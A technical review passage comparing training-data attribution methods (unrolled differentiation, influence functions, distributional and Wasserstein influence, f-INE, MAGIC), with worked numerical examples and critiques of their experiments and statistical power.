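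$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\delta_t\,\nabla\ell_j(\theta_t),\qquad r_0=0.$$

Here $\delta_t$ is 1 if the batch contains $z_j$ and 0 if not, $\ell_j$ is the loss on $z_j$, and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's average loss. The last term adds back $z_j$'s contribution to the weight update at this step. The term with $H_t$ carries forward the effects of earlier steps, which later training partly corrects where the loss curves upwards.

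Take a model that consists of one number, $\theta$, and fits ten data points by minimising half the squared distance to each. Their average is 5, and one of them is 14. Suppose $\theta$ has already reached 5, and training continues on all ten points with a step size of 0.5. The recursion for the 14 is then

$$r_{t+1}=0.5\,r_t+\frac{0.5}{10}(5-14)=0.5\,r_t-0.45.$$

The response goes from 0 to −0.45, −0.675 and −0.7875, and settles at −0.9. The predicted model without the 14 is therefore 4.1. The true answer is $36/9=4$. The prediction is 0.1 too high because it extrapolates from the effect of a tiny change in the 14's weight to the effect of removing it.

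Mlodozeniec and colleagues print the same recursion but then divide the response by the number of training examples, $n$. The recursion already includes that factor, since $z_j$ is in only a fraction $b/n$ of the batches, so following their formulas would make the shift $n$ times too small. The error is probably only in the formulas, because their predictions match retraining too well for the code to contain it.

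The recursion runs alongside training and needs only Hessian-vector products. Its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. But each training example needs its own response, which has as many entries as the network has weights, so scoring every example in a large dataset this way would take extremely large amounts of compute and memory.

### The link to influence functions

Influence functions are much cheaper because they use only the final weights. In the example with ten numbers, the influence function gives −0.9 immediately, the value that the recursion approaches. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that this also happens in networks whose loss has many minima. As training continues, the response converges to

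$$\frac1n H^{+}g_j+\text{a component in flat directions},$$

with $g_j$ and $H$ calculated at the minimum that the run reached. $H^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the curvature where there is some and ignores directions in which the loss is flat. Different runs can reach different minima, and each gets its own influence function.

The theorem doesn't require the loss to be convex, but it does have other conditions:

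- Training draws each batch independently, and the step sizes shrink towards zero, slowly enough that their sum is infinite.
- The gradients and curvature are bounded and change smoothly, and the weights and response stay bounded.
- The run ends at a local minimum. At a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction, the response would be expected to grow without limit.
- At the minimum, the gradient of $z_j$'s loss has no component in flat directions, and the nonzero curvatures aren't arbitrarily close to zero.
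- Near the minima, training with infinitely small steps would converge at a uniform rate, along paths of limited length.

Flat directions are common in neural networks. Suppose a network's predictions depend on two of its weights only through their product. Weights of 2 and 3 then fit the data exactly as well as 1 and 6, and a training example may affect which pair a run ends up with. An influence function misses this effect, which depends on the path of training and may never converge. The omission doesn't matter if the query's output also depends only on the product, but the output may change along other flat directions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested a small network on the concrete data and found that ignoring flat directions hardly changed the predictions. In generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, the component that influence functions miss is exactly zero. The score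 that Kreer and colleagues calculate from nearby weights includes flat directions, but the user's choice of $\gamma$ determines how much they count.

A larger gap in the theorem is that it compares two estimates with each other, not with the results of retraining. Both estimates describe the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, but removing the example can lead training to a different solution, even with a fixed seed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that influence functions still predict the distribution better than they predict individual runs. This is plausible if removing the example moves about as many runs from one solution to another as it moves the other way, because the distribution then stays much the same.

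In practice, training stops after a limited number of steps. On the concrete data, the correlation between the changes predicted by unrolled differentiation and by influence functions reached about 90% late in training and was higher with smaller step sizes.

### A second argument, from low-temperature distributions

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't follow training at all. It assumes that the final weights come from a Boltzmann distribution,

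$$p_\varepsilon(\theta)\propto\exp\!\big(-\beta\,[L(\theta)-\varepsilon\,\ell_j(\theta)]\big),$$

where $L$ is the average training loss. In this formula, $\varepsilon=1/n$ removes $z_j$. The constant $\beta$ is the inverse of the temperature, and as it grows, nearly all the probability moves to the weights with the lowest loss. This is the long-run distribution of a training method that adds random noise to each gradient step.

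Suppose we want to turn samples from $p_0$ into samples from $p_\varepsilon$ by moving each set of weights smoothly, by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. The theorem states that, for small enough $\varepsilon$ and in the limit of zero temperature, the influence function gives the best direction at the minima. The best direction is the one that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) divided by $\beta$.

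The proof requires bounded derivatives and a loss that reaches its minimum, and it again excludes nonzero curvatures arbitrarily close to zero. It also assumes that $z_j$ has the same loss at every global minimum. This last condition holds for a network that can fit all its training data perfectly, but it rules out cases where some global minima have a higher loss on $z_j$ than others.

Even the best small change to a run's weights can't move it from one isolated minimum to another. Suppose half of all runs reach a minimum where the query's output is 0 and half reach one where it is 10. If removing a training example raised the share at 0 to 60%, the mean output would fall from 5 to 4. Influence functions would not capture this change because they only adjust each run's weights near the minimum it already reached. Ordinary training also often stops somewhere other than a global minimum, and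 at a nonzero temperature if it has a temperature at all.

### Experiments on distributional influence

The clearest case of an example like K comes from a synthetic regression problem with one input. Removing the training point $x_{30}$ changed the average prediction at a test input the most. But $x_{31}$ had the largest Wasserstein influence, because removing it made the predictions much more spread out, though it moved the average only modestly. Ranking points by mean influence alone would have underestimated how much $x_{31}$ reduced the variation between runs.

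Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked the predictions against retraining on UCI Concrete, a dataset for predicting the strength of concrete from eight measurements. They trained 50 networks on all the data, used unrolled differentiation to predict the effect of removing a random 10% of it, and then retrained without that 10%. The predicted outputs were closer than the original outputs to those of the retrained networks, both in their means and in Wasserstein distance. This shows that the method does better than predicting no change, which is a weak baseline.

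An experiment on MNIST used influence functions to look for training images that affect the variance of an output but hardly affect its mean. Retraining without these images changed the variance as predicted. The images that would reduce the variance differed from those with the largest effect on the mean. This is evidence that influence functions can find some such examples, at least when the predicted effect is large.

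The larger experiments provide less evidence about the shape of the distribution. For an image generator trained on artworks, mean influence, Wasserstein influence and influence on a single model gave different lists of influential training images. The comparison used five models and doesn't establish which list is most accurate.

In another experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and used influence functions to choose 5,000 of the 50,000 training images to remove. They made a separate list for each model and one shared list of the images whose removal should lower validation loss most on average across the models. Removing the images on either kind of list improved on training with all the data, but the shared list helped more. If influence functions predicted individual runs perfectly, the separate lists should do at least as well. The result supports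 averaging, but the experiment used only mean influence, and the shared list also had less method noise because it combined scores from ten models.

### Testing predictions of the whole distribution

The linear datamodeling score tests whether a method ranks training subsets correctly by mean output. Mlodozeniec and colleagues generalise it to other measures of influence. For each subset $S_m$, let $D_m$ be the distributional influence of the removed data according to retraining, and $\hat D_m$ the method's prediction. The distributional LDS is the Spearman correlation

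$$\rho\big(\{D_m\}_{m=1}^{M},\ \{\hat D_m\}_{m=1}^{M}\big).$$

Mean influence gives the ordinary LDS, while Wasserstein influence also rewards a method for predicting changes in spread and shape.

The tests of the Wasserstein LDS used the concrete data and MNIST, with 20 random subsets that each left out 10% of the training data, and 50 models per subset. On this measure, influence functions did better with the full Hessian than with one that ignores interactions between parameter blocks, a difference the ordinary LDS had not shown. Only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance well. This limits what one can conclude from the MNIST images, because finding a few examples with large predicted effects on variance is easier than ranking random subsets correctly.

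The size of the predictions also matters. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ordinary LDS unchanged, but it can change a ranking by Wasserstein distance or variance. Predictions made with approximate Hessians are often off by a large factor. Mlodozeniec and colleagues correct this by choosing a multiplier $\alpha$ so that $\alpha\tilde H^{+}Hv$ is as close as possible to $v$, where $\tilde H$ is the approximate Hessian and the vectors $v$ are training gradients. The correction needs no retraining, and it slightly improved the Wasserstein and variance results.

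They argue that the new measures add information because these measures rank the subsets differently. The table compares each ranking with the ranking by the absolute value of mean influence. The rank distance is the total number of places the subsets move between the two rankings.

| Data | Other ranking | Rank distance (maximum 200) | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Wasserstein | 27.4 | 47% |
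| Concrete | Variance increase | 129.7 | 8% |
| MNIST | Wasserstein | 32.2 | 54% |
| MNIST | Variance increase | 106.3 | 11% |

Two random orders of 20 subsets would have an average distance of 133 and an overlap of 10%. The variance rankings are therefore almost unrelated to the mean rankings, especially on the concrete data, but noise would also make them look unrelated. If the outputs are normally distributed, a variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20%, so subsets whose true variances differ by less than that will often be ranked in the wrong order. Unrolled differentiation's better results suggest that the variance rankings aren't pure noise. Ranking the subsets again with new seeds would show how much of the order is reproducible.

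The top 10% is also only two of the 20 subsets, and both networks were small. Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend the Wasserstein version as the default for benchmarks and write that it requires almost no extra computation, which is true only for evaluators who already train many models per subset. Park and colleagues trained five per subset, and a variance estimated from five runs has a standard error of about 70%.

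### How many runs a change in variance needs

The number of runs needed to detect a change in variance depends on the ratio $R$ between the variances without and with the example. For normally distributed outputs, the logarithm of an estimated variance has a variance of about $2/n$, where $n$ is now the number of runs. An 80% chance of detecting the change at the 0.05 level therefore takes about

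$$n=\frac{4\,(1-\rho^2)\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln R)^2}$$

runs with the example and as many without it. As before, $\rho$ is the correlation between the outputs of matched runs, and is zero for unmatched seeds.

| Change to detect | Runs in each group, unmatched seeds | Runs in each group, matched seeds with $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shifts by 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 | 157 |
| Variance rises by 10% | 3,450 | 660 |
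| Variance rises by 50% | 190 | 36 |

Matching seeds helps less with variances, because it multiplies the number of runs needed by $1-\rho^2$ instead of $1-\rho$. A change in variance can still be easier to detect than a change in mean. A 10% rise in the standard deviation, which is a 21% rise in the variance, takes about 860 runs to detect with unmatched seeds, fewer than a shift in the mean of 0.1 standard deviations. But with 50 runs in each group, the variance would have to more than double for the change to have an 80% chance of being detected. Removing $x_{31}$ might change it that much, but removing one ordinary image from a large dataset almost certainly won't.

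Occasional failures make variances much harder to estimate. If 2% of training runs fail badly, a set of 50 runs has a 36% chance of containing no failures, and the variance estimated from it will then be far too low.

Another problem is that the Wasserstein distance between two independent sets of outputs is positive even when the underlying distribution hasn't changed. Two sets of 50 outputs from the same normal distribution are typically about 0.3 standard deviations apart. Evaluators can estimate this baseline by comparing two sets of models trained on the same data. Predictions made by shifting existing models don't have this baseline, because a shift of zero gives a distance of zero.

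### Uncertainty estimated from a single model

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, also score training data by how much more uncertain the prediction would be without it, but need only one trained model. They replace the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every prediction a mean and a variance. Two inputs count as related if the gradients of the network's output on them have a large dot product. Adding training data related to a query makes the process's prediction for it less uncertain.

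Let $v(S)$ be the variance at the query given the training data $S$. The score of a set of examples $A$ is the information lost by removing it:

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{v(S\setminus A)}{v(S)}.$$

For a single example, the added variance is

$$v(S\setminus j)-v(S)=\frac{c_j^2}{\sigma^2-v_j},$$

where $c_j$ is the covariance between the predictions for $z_j$ and the query, $v_j$ is the variance of the prediction for $z_j$, and $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise in the labels. All of them are calculated with the full training data. The covariance resembles an influence function without the part that depends on labels, and squaring it removes the sign.

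The method can account for duplicates because it scores sets directly. Suppose two training examples are identical to the query, the variance before seeing any data is 1, and $\sigma^2=0.1$. The variance is 0.048 with both copies, 0.091 with one and 1 with none. Removing one copy loses 0.32 nats (bits, but with the natural logarithm), while removing both loses 1.52, more than twice the sum of the two separate scores.

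This uncertainty is different from the variance between training runs. In the Gaussian process, removing data can never reduce the variance, but on MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found images whose removal made runs agree more. Labels also have no effect on the calculation once the network has been trained, so a mislabelled image gets the same score as a correctly labelled one with the same gradients, even though a wrong label could easily make training less consistent. Tailor and colleagues tune $\sigma^2$ on held-out data, over a range from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{6}$, which doesn't tie the size of the uncertainty to how much real runs differ.

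Their experiments test whether the scores find useful or important data. One was a poisoning test like that of Karthikeyan and Søgaard, which added small patterns and wrong labels to 1% of CIFAR-10's training images. For each test image with a pattern, 50 of the altered training images were responsible. The information-loss score ranked all 50 at the top, while EK-FAC influence functions found about 6% of them and TRAK about 1%. But a simple comparison of the network's internal representations of the images found 98.5%, so this task doesn't require a measure of uncertainty. Tailor and colleagues also removed high-scoring images and retrained. Removing the images their methods chose caused more misclassifications than removing those chosen by the alternatives on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and slightly more than TRAK's choices on CIFAR-10. None of these experiments compares the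 predicted increase in uncertainty with the change in variance between retrained models, which the same retraining procedure could measure with more seeds.

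## Measuring influence by how easily two sets of runs can be told apart

Panda and colleagues define a training example's f-influence by how reliably someone could tell, from the output of one trained model, whether the example was in its training data. If guessing would work almost as well, the example's effect is hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between runs. Their algorithm for estimating f-influence is called f-INE. Both the measure and the algorithm also work for groups of examples.

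### Two examples with the same average effect

Panda and colleagues start with two training examples suspected of doing harm. Removing $d_1$ always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing $d_2$ raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise changes nothing. The average gain is 0.1 points for both, but its standard deviation is zero for $d_1$ and $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9}=0.3$ points for $d_2$.

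Someone who can retrain only once and wants a reliable gain is better off removing $d_1$, because removing $d_2$ has a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Removing $d_2$ is better for someone who trains ten models and keeps the best, because at least one of the ten will gain the full point with probability $1-0.9^{10}\approx0.65$. The best model therefore gains about 0.65 points on average, compared with 0.1 for $d_1$.

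### The trade-off curve

Let $P$ be the distribution of the query's loss over runs with the example, and $Q$ the distribution over runs without it. A test looks at the loss from one run and guesses which of the two it came from. Its false-positive rate $\alpha$ is the share of runs with the example that it wrongly classifies as runs without it. Its false-negative rate $\beta$ is the share of runs without the example that it fails to recognise. The trade-off curve gives the lowest $\beta$ that any test can achieve for each $\alpha$:

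$$T(P,Q)(\alpha)=\inf\{\beta_\phi : \alpha_\phi\le\alpha\},$$

where $\phi$ ranges over all possible tests. If the example makes no difference, the curve is the straight line $1-\alpha$, which pure guessing achieves. The lower the curve, the more influence the example has.

The curve comes from research on differential privacy, which aims to guarantee that nobody can tell from a published result whether a particular person's record was in the data. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) defines privacy by how low this curve can go. Changing the units of the loss changes a Wasserstein distance but not the curve. The curve therefore shows how detectable an effect is, but not whether it is large enough to matter.

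Two curves can cross. Suppose ordinary training noise gives accuracy a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The best tests for the removal of $d_1$ and $d_2$ then have these false-negative rates:

| False-positive rate | Removal of $d_1$ | Removal of $d_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 89% |
| 20% | 63% | 72% |

A test detects the removal of $d_2$ more often than the removal of $d_1$ at low false-positive rates but less often at high ones, so neither example is more influential at every rate. Panda and colleagues associate a low false-positive rate with consistent effects, but here a low rate favours the rare effect of $d_2$, because only a large jump stands out from the noise.

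### One number for two normal distributions

The curves can't cross if every $P$ and $Q$ are normal distributions with equal standard deviations. The curve then depends only on $\mu$, the difference between their means divided by the standard deviation:

$$G_\mu(\alpha)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\mu\big).$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Suppose a query's loss averages 0.50 with an example and 0.55 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases. Then $\mu=1$, and a test with a 5% false-positive rate misses $\Phi(1.645-1)\approx74\%$ of the runs without the example. With $\mu=3$ it would miss only 9%. Any point on the curve is enough to recover $\mu$:

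$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta).$$

Unlike the p-value of a $t$-test, $\mu$ doesn't depend on how many runs the researcher collects. An effect one tenth the size of the training noise has $\mu=0.1$. Even the best test with equal error rates would be wrong 48% of the time.

Panda and colleagues allow $\mu$ to be negative to show the direction of the effect. The trade-off curve is the same for shifts of $+1$ and $-1$, so the sign has to come from a convention, such as always treating a high loss as evidence that the example was absent.

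A single $\mu$ also can't describe a change in spread. Suppose removing an example leaves the mean unchanged but triples the standard deviation. A test whose threshold is $t$ original standard deviations above the mean gives $\mu=t-t/3=2t/3$, which is 1.33 at $t=2$ and −1.33 at $t=-2$. The value of $\mu$ therefore depends on where the researcher puts the threshold.

### Why many training steps might restore a ranking

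Panda and colleagues argue that the normal case is the one that matters in practice, because training consists of many small steps. They borrow the argument from Dong and colleagues, who considered an observer who sees the result of every step and combines the evidence. If step $i$ alone has influence $\mu_i$, the combined influence is at most

$$\mu=\sqrt{\mu_1^2+\dots+\mu_k^2}.$$

A hundred steps with $\mu_i=0.1$ therefore give at most $\mu=1$. A version of the central limit theorem implies that, even if individual steps don't have normal distributions, the combined curve approaches some $G_\mu$ as the number of steps grows, provided that the total evidence stays finite and no single step contributes a noticeable share of it. Panda and colleagues conclude that a single number describes the influence of any example in a long training run, so examples can always be ranked.

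Ordinary training doesn't obviously meet those conditions. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) explains that private training limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise at every step, so each step reveals little. Ordinary training adds no such noise. An observer who knew the data and saw every update could usually work out which examples each batch contained, so a single step could be enough to tell the two sets of runs apart.

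The combined curve is also only a bound for anyone who sees just the finished model, because that model contains less information than the full record of training. If the bound is 1 for one example and 2 for another, their true values could be 0.9 and 0.3, which would reverse the ranking. The true curve also may not have a normal shape even if the bound does. The paper by Panda and colleagues defines f-influence as the exact curve, but their ICLR 2026 poster defines it as a bound. Under the poster's definition, an example that satisfies the definition for $\mu=1$ also satisfies it for $\mu=2$.

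Rare events are a further exception. Pandey, Maleki and Kulkarni (2025), in *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I*, show that when each step has a tiny chance of producing some event, the total number of events approaches a Poisson distribution, and the combined curve doesn't become normal however many steps there are. The example $d_2$ could work this way. Without it, each step might have a small chance of jumping to a better solution, adding up to 10% over the whole run. The theorem would then not cover one of the two examples that Panda and colleagues used to motivate it.

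### The f-INE algorithm

Panda and colleagues note that measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of retrainings. f-INE instead collects its samples during training:

1. Train a main model and an auxiliary model on all the data, from different starting weights.
2. After each pass through the data, draw two random batches that don't contain the example, and add the example to the first.
3. In the main model, take the dot product of the query's gradient with each training gradient in a batch, and average over the batch. This gives one "with" value and one "without" value.
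4. Compute the same average for the first batch in the auxiliary model and subtract it from both values. This is meant to remove trends that make successive values depend on each other.
5. When training ends, choose a threshold. The share of "with" values at or above it is $\alpha$, and the share of "without" values at or below it is $\beta$. Convert the two rates into $\mu$.
6. Repeat for every threshold between the smallest and largest values, and keep the $\mu$ that is largest in magnitude.

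The method's computing requirements grow with the size of the data and the network in the same way as TracIn's. Panda and colleagues call it a single-run method, although it trains two models.

### What the algorithm actually compares

The definition compares runs with the example to runs without it, but both of f-INE's models train on the example. The "without" values therefore measure how a model that has already trained on the example responds to a batch that lacks it, not how training would have gone if the example had been left out.

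Privacy researchers who test models with very few runs leave some examples out of training. The method in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) randomly includes or excludes many examples in the same run, and *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) compares this design to a randomised controlled trial. Nasr and colleagues, whose work inspired f-INE's use of individual steps, need two training runs and must know what kind of noise the training algorithm adds.

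The example contributes little to f-INE's samples. Suppose a batch contains 64 other examples, and the example's dot product with the query is three standard deviations above average. Adding the example raises the batch average by 3/65 of a standard deviation, but that average varies between batches by 1/8 of a standard deviation. This gives a $\mu$ of about 0.37, and changes during training would lower it further.

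Sampling error can easily be that large. With 100 independent values in each list and no real effect, the standard error of $\mu$ is about 0.18 for a threshold at the median and 0.41 for one with 2% of the values above it. Choosing the largest result over all thresholds favours the thresholds with the largest errors.

The printed rule fails at extreme thresholds. When the threshold is just below the largest value overall, only one of the two lists has a value above it, so one of the error rates is exactly 0 or 1 and $\mu$ is infinite. The code must avoid this somehow, perhaps by replacing zero with a small number, but the score then depends on that number. If the highest of 100 "without" values exceeds every "with" value, replacing zero with one in a thousand gives $\mu=3.09-2.33=0.76$, while replacing it with one in a million gives 2.43.

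Choosing the best threshold after seeing the data has caused errors in privacy research too. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) recalculated earlier audits that had done this in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*. The audits had reported leaks above the theoretical maximum up to four times as often as their stated confidence level allowed. Valid methods gave estimates 5% to 93% lower. One remedy is to choose the threshold on half of the data and measure the error rates on the other half.

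f-INE could also use a placebo test. Running its last two steps on two lists that both lack the example would show what scores chance alone produces. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, work out such a baseline mathematically for linear regression, where they ask when the largest influence in a dataset is greater than sampling variation would explain.

The subtraction in step 4 creates another artefact, which Panda and colleagues do not discuss. The "with" value and the auxiliary value come from the same batch, so the subtraction largely cancels that batch's peculiarities. The "without" value comes from a different batch, so the subtraction leaves that batch's peculiarities in place and adds those of the other. The "without" list will therefore tend to be more spread out even if the example has no effect. If its standard deviation is twice that of the "with" list,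 a threshold two "with" standard deviations above the shared mean gives $\alpha=2.3\%$, $\beta=84\%$ and $\mu=1$. A threshold the same distance below the mean gives $\mu=-1$. Subtracting a separate auxiliary value for the second batch would avoid this.

### Results on images

Panda and colleagues first tested stability by training a small network on part of MNIST with two data orders that differed only in the positions of two images of the digit 1. When one of these images came later in the order, its TracIn score fell from 9.86 to 3.87 and its TRAK score from 6.04 to 3.52, but its f-INE score fell only from 2.76 to 2.44. They also compared the sets of images that each method selected with different seeds, measuring overlap as the number of images in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.938 for f-INE, 0.736 for TRAK, 0.567 for influence functions and 0.564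 for TracIn.

This stability did little to improve accuracy. Panda and colleagues mislabelled 20% of the MNIST images and ranked all of them by self-influence. f-INE was only 0.05% better than TracIn at finding the wrong labels, although it beat influence functions by 3.83% and TRAK by 13.85% on average. On CIFAR-10, f-INE and TracIn again performed about equally. Using the whole distribution of dot products instead of their sum therefore barely helped on this task.

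### Results on a language model

The results on the language model Llama-3.1-8B are more favourable. Panda and colleagues added 50 biased answers about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, a set of instructions and answers, and fine-tuned the model on the combined data. The model's negative responses rose by 40% on Biden and 60% on abortion. They then used ten multiple-choice questions on each topic as queries to search for the biased training examples.

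The f-INE paper compares its method with LESS, a variant of TracIn for language models that averages the cosine similarity of gradients over checkpoints. Both methods used 100 checkpoints per run, and results were averaged over three seeds. For Biden, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the 50 biased examples, against 44% for LESS and the 20% expected from a random ranking. f-INE also did better than LESS on abortion.

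The f-INE scores also varied less between seeds than the LESS scores. For each training example, Panda and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the scores over the three seeds by the absolute value of their mean. Averaged over all the data, this coefficient of variation was 64% lower for f-INE.

The coefficient of variation is hard to interpret when scores are close to zero. For scores of −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03 it is 2, but adding 0.1 to each score lowers it to 0.18 without making the scores any more informative. Taking the maximum over thresholds, as the main text of the paper describes, raises scores in a similar way even when there is no effect. The correlation between rankings from different seeds would be a fairer comparison.

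Panda and colleagues attribute f-INE's advantage to the tails of the distributions. Their example is a biased short story about Biden's childhood, for which the "with" and "without" values had similar means, but the "without" values had a long tail to the right. The story scored 2.64 with f-INE, placing it in the top 10%, and 0.04 with LESS. The two scores are on different scales, so the ranks are more informative.

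That tail is weak evidence about the story, because it came from batches that didn't include the story. Other biased examples in those batches may have matched the query unusually well, and the uneven subtraction in step 4 could also have widened the distribution. The figure's labels may be swapped. But if they are correct, the printed formula gives a positive score when batches *without* the story match the query better, and one would expect the opposite if the story taught the model the bias.

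None of these experiments compares $\mu$ with the outputs of models retrained without the examples, so the agreement between seeds doesn't show that the scores are accurate. A direct check would be feasible on the small MNIST network. With 200 training runs with a group of images and 200 without it, the standard error of a small $\mu$ would be about 0.1, which is small enough to test f-INE on groups with a substantial effect.

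## Attributing one fixed training run instead of an average

Expected scores, variances and distributional influence all describe what a training recipe tends to produce across random seeds, but someone investigating a deployed model usually wants to explain that particular model. If a chatbot gave a customer dangerous advice, for example, the investigator wants to know which training examples led that chatbot to give it.

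An average can mislead the investigator. The invented example B helped on average but scored −11 in run 2, so if the company deployed the model from that run, B made the deployed model worse.

Ilyas and Engstrom make the case by splitting up a method's prediction error. Let $\hat f(S)$ be the predicted output after training on $S$. Averaged over the random choices $\xi$, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(\hat f(S)-f(S,\xi))^2\big]=\big(\hat f(S)-F(S)\big)^2+\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(f(S,\xi)-F(S))^2\big].$$

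A better method can shrink the first term. The second is the variance of the training noise, which no prediction based on the data alone can reduce. If $\xi$ is fixed, the output depends only on the data, so it can be predicted perfectly. Ilyas and Engstrom call attribution in this setting single-model attribution.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treat anything specific to one seed as noise. They also complain that attribution papers often confuse retraining on reshuffled data with holding the actual run fixed, and cite Mlodozeniec and colleagues as an example. The example seems unfair, because that paper states clearly that it aims to predict the distribution over runs.

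### How MAGIC works

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, gives each training example an importance $u_i$ that multiplies its loss. The normal value is 1, and 0 removes the example. With the starting weights, batches and all other random choices fixed, the query's output is a function $f(u)$ of these importances. MAGIC computes the exact derivative of $f$ with respect to every $u_i$ and predicts the effect of removing a set of examples $R$ as

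$$f(\text{without }R)-f(\text{all data})\approx-\sum_{i\in R}\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i}.$$

The derivative has to account for all of training, because a change in one step alters the starting weights of every later step. Unrolled differentiation follows this effect forwards, with a separate calculation for each training example. MAGIC works backwards from the query, so it covers all training examples at once but needs a separate calculation for each query.

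Take again the model that consists of one number, $\theta$, and fits ten data points with a step size of 0.5. It has reached 5, the average of the data, and one data point is 14. If the query's output is $\theta$ itself, the backward calculation goes as follows:

1. A change to $\theta$ after the last step changes the output by the same amount, so its multiplier is 1.
2. Each training step halves any earlier change to $\theta$, so the multiplier is 0.5 one step earlier, 0.25 two steps earlier, and so on.
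3. In every step, the 14 pulls $\theta$ up by $\frac{0.5}{10}(14-5)=0.45$. Multiplying this by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on gives contributions that add up to 0.9.

Removing the 14 should therefore lower the output by 0.9, which matches the forward calculation. The multipliers are the same for every data point, so scoring another one takes hardly any extra work. For example, a data point of 4 contributes −0.05 in the last step and −0.1 in total.

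Doing this for a real network requires its past weights in reverse order, and saving all of them would take too much memory. MAGIC uses the REPLAY algorithm, which saves a few snapshots and recomputes the rest, taking about $T+T\log T$ steps for $T$ training steps. Ilyas and Engstrom report that attributing one query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single CIFAR-10 query, MAGIC is 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK or EK-FAC, but its total computation grows in proportion to the number of queries, while theirs stays roughly constant.

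MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's importance should roughly double the change in the output. Many standard recipes don't meet this condition, so engineers have to modify them. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps. The smoothness requirement is a serious limitation for investigating deployed models, because if the developer's recipe wasn't smooth, the investigator would have to train a modified model and attribute that one instead.

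### How well MAGIC predicts retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), using the same random choices in every retraining. When they removed a random 1% of the training data, the LDS was 0.96 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions. The best earlier methods reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed more data, because it extrapolates in a straight line from the full dataset.

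*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) reports somewhat lower scores for the same type of image classifier. Over ten seeds, MAGIC's average LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from short stories, the average was above 0.99 in both cases. Fine-tuning may be easier to predict because it starts from a trained model and usually changes it less than training from scratch does.

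TRAK averages over models, but the test scores predictions about one run, so the comparison with TRAK partly reflects a difference in targets. Suppose the retrained outputs vary partly because $F(S)$ varies and partly because of unrelated, run-specific effects with $c$ times as much variance. A method that predicted $F(S)$ perfectly would then have a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{1+c}$ with the run's outputs, or 0.5 for $c=3$. Ilyas and Engstrom don't measure $c$, so their results don't show how well TRAK predicts the average.

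Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation MAGIC needs for many queries. One backward pass can attribute any weighted sum of queries, so they computed scores for a few well-chosen sums and estimated the individual queries' scores from them. For 500 CIFAR-10 queries, using 100 backward passes instead of 500 lowered the LDS from 0.91 to 0.45.

### Why long training runs are harder

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to language models they trained from scratch. Half of the training data was web text and half was arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single facts such as $88\times2=176$, verbal procedures and computer code. The queries were problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order that never occurred in the training data.

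On a model with 86 million parameters, MAGIC failed over the full run of 30,518 steps. The derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step backwards. At 0.45% per step, it would grow by a factor of about $10^{59}$ over the whole run, but single-precision arithmetic can't represent numbers above about $3\times10^{38}$. As a result, 45% of the training blocks, each 512 tokens long, had no finite score. Lee and colleagues then limited the size of the derivative. This made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. They retrained on just 12 subsets per seed, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.22 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.7. That rules out near-perfect predictions, but the scores could be anything from useless to moderately good.

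More precise arithmetic would prevent the overflow but probably wouldn't make the predictions accurate. A derivative this large means that training magnifies a tiny early change until it is no longer tiny, and a straight-line extrapolation then no longer predicts its effect.

MAGIC did much better over short windows. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, trained each for another 100 steps, and attributed only those steps. The median LDS was 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the one where the model was just starting to solve the test problems. On the smaller model, with batches of 256 blocks, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400.

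These windows used larger batches, a different learning rate and data that the original run hadn't reached yet, so they were not segments of that run. The results therefore support using MAGIC for a short final phase such as fine-tuning, but they don't show which data the finished model learned arithmetic from.

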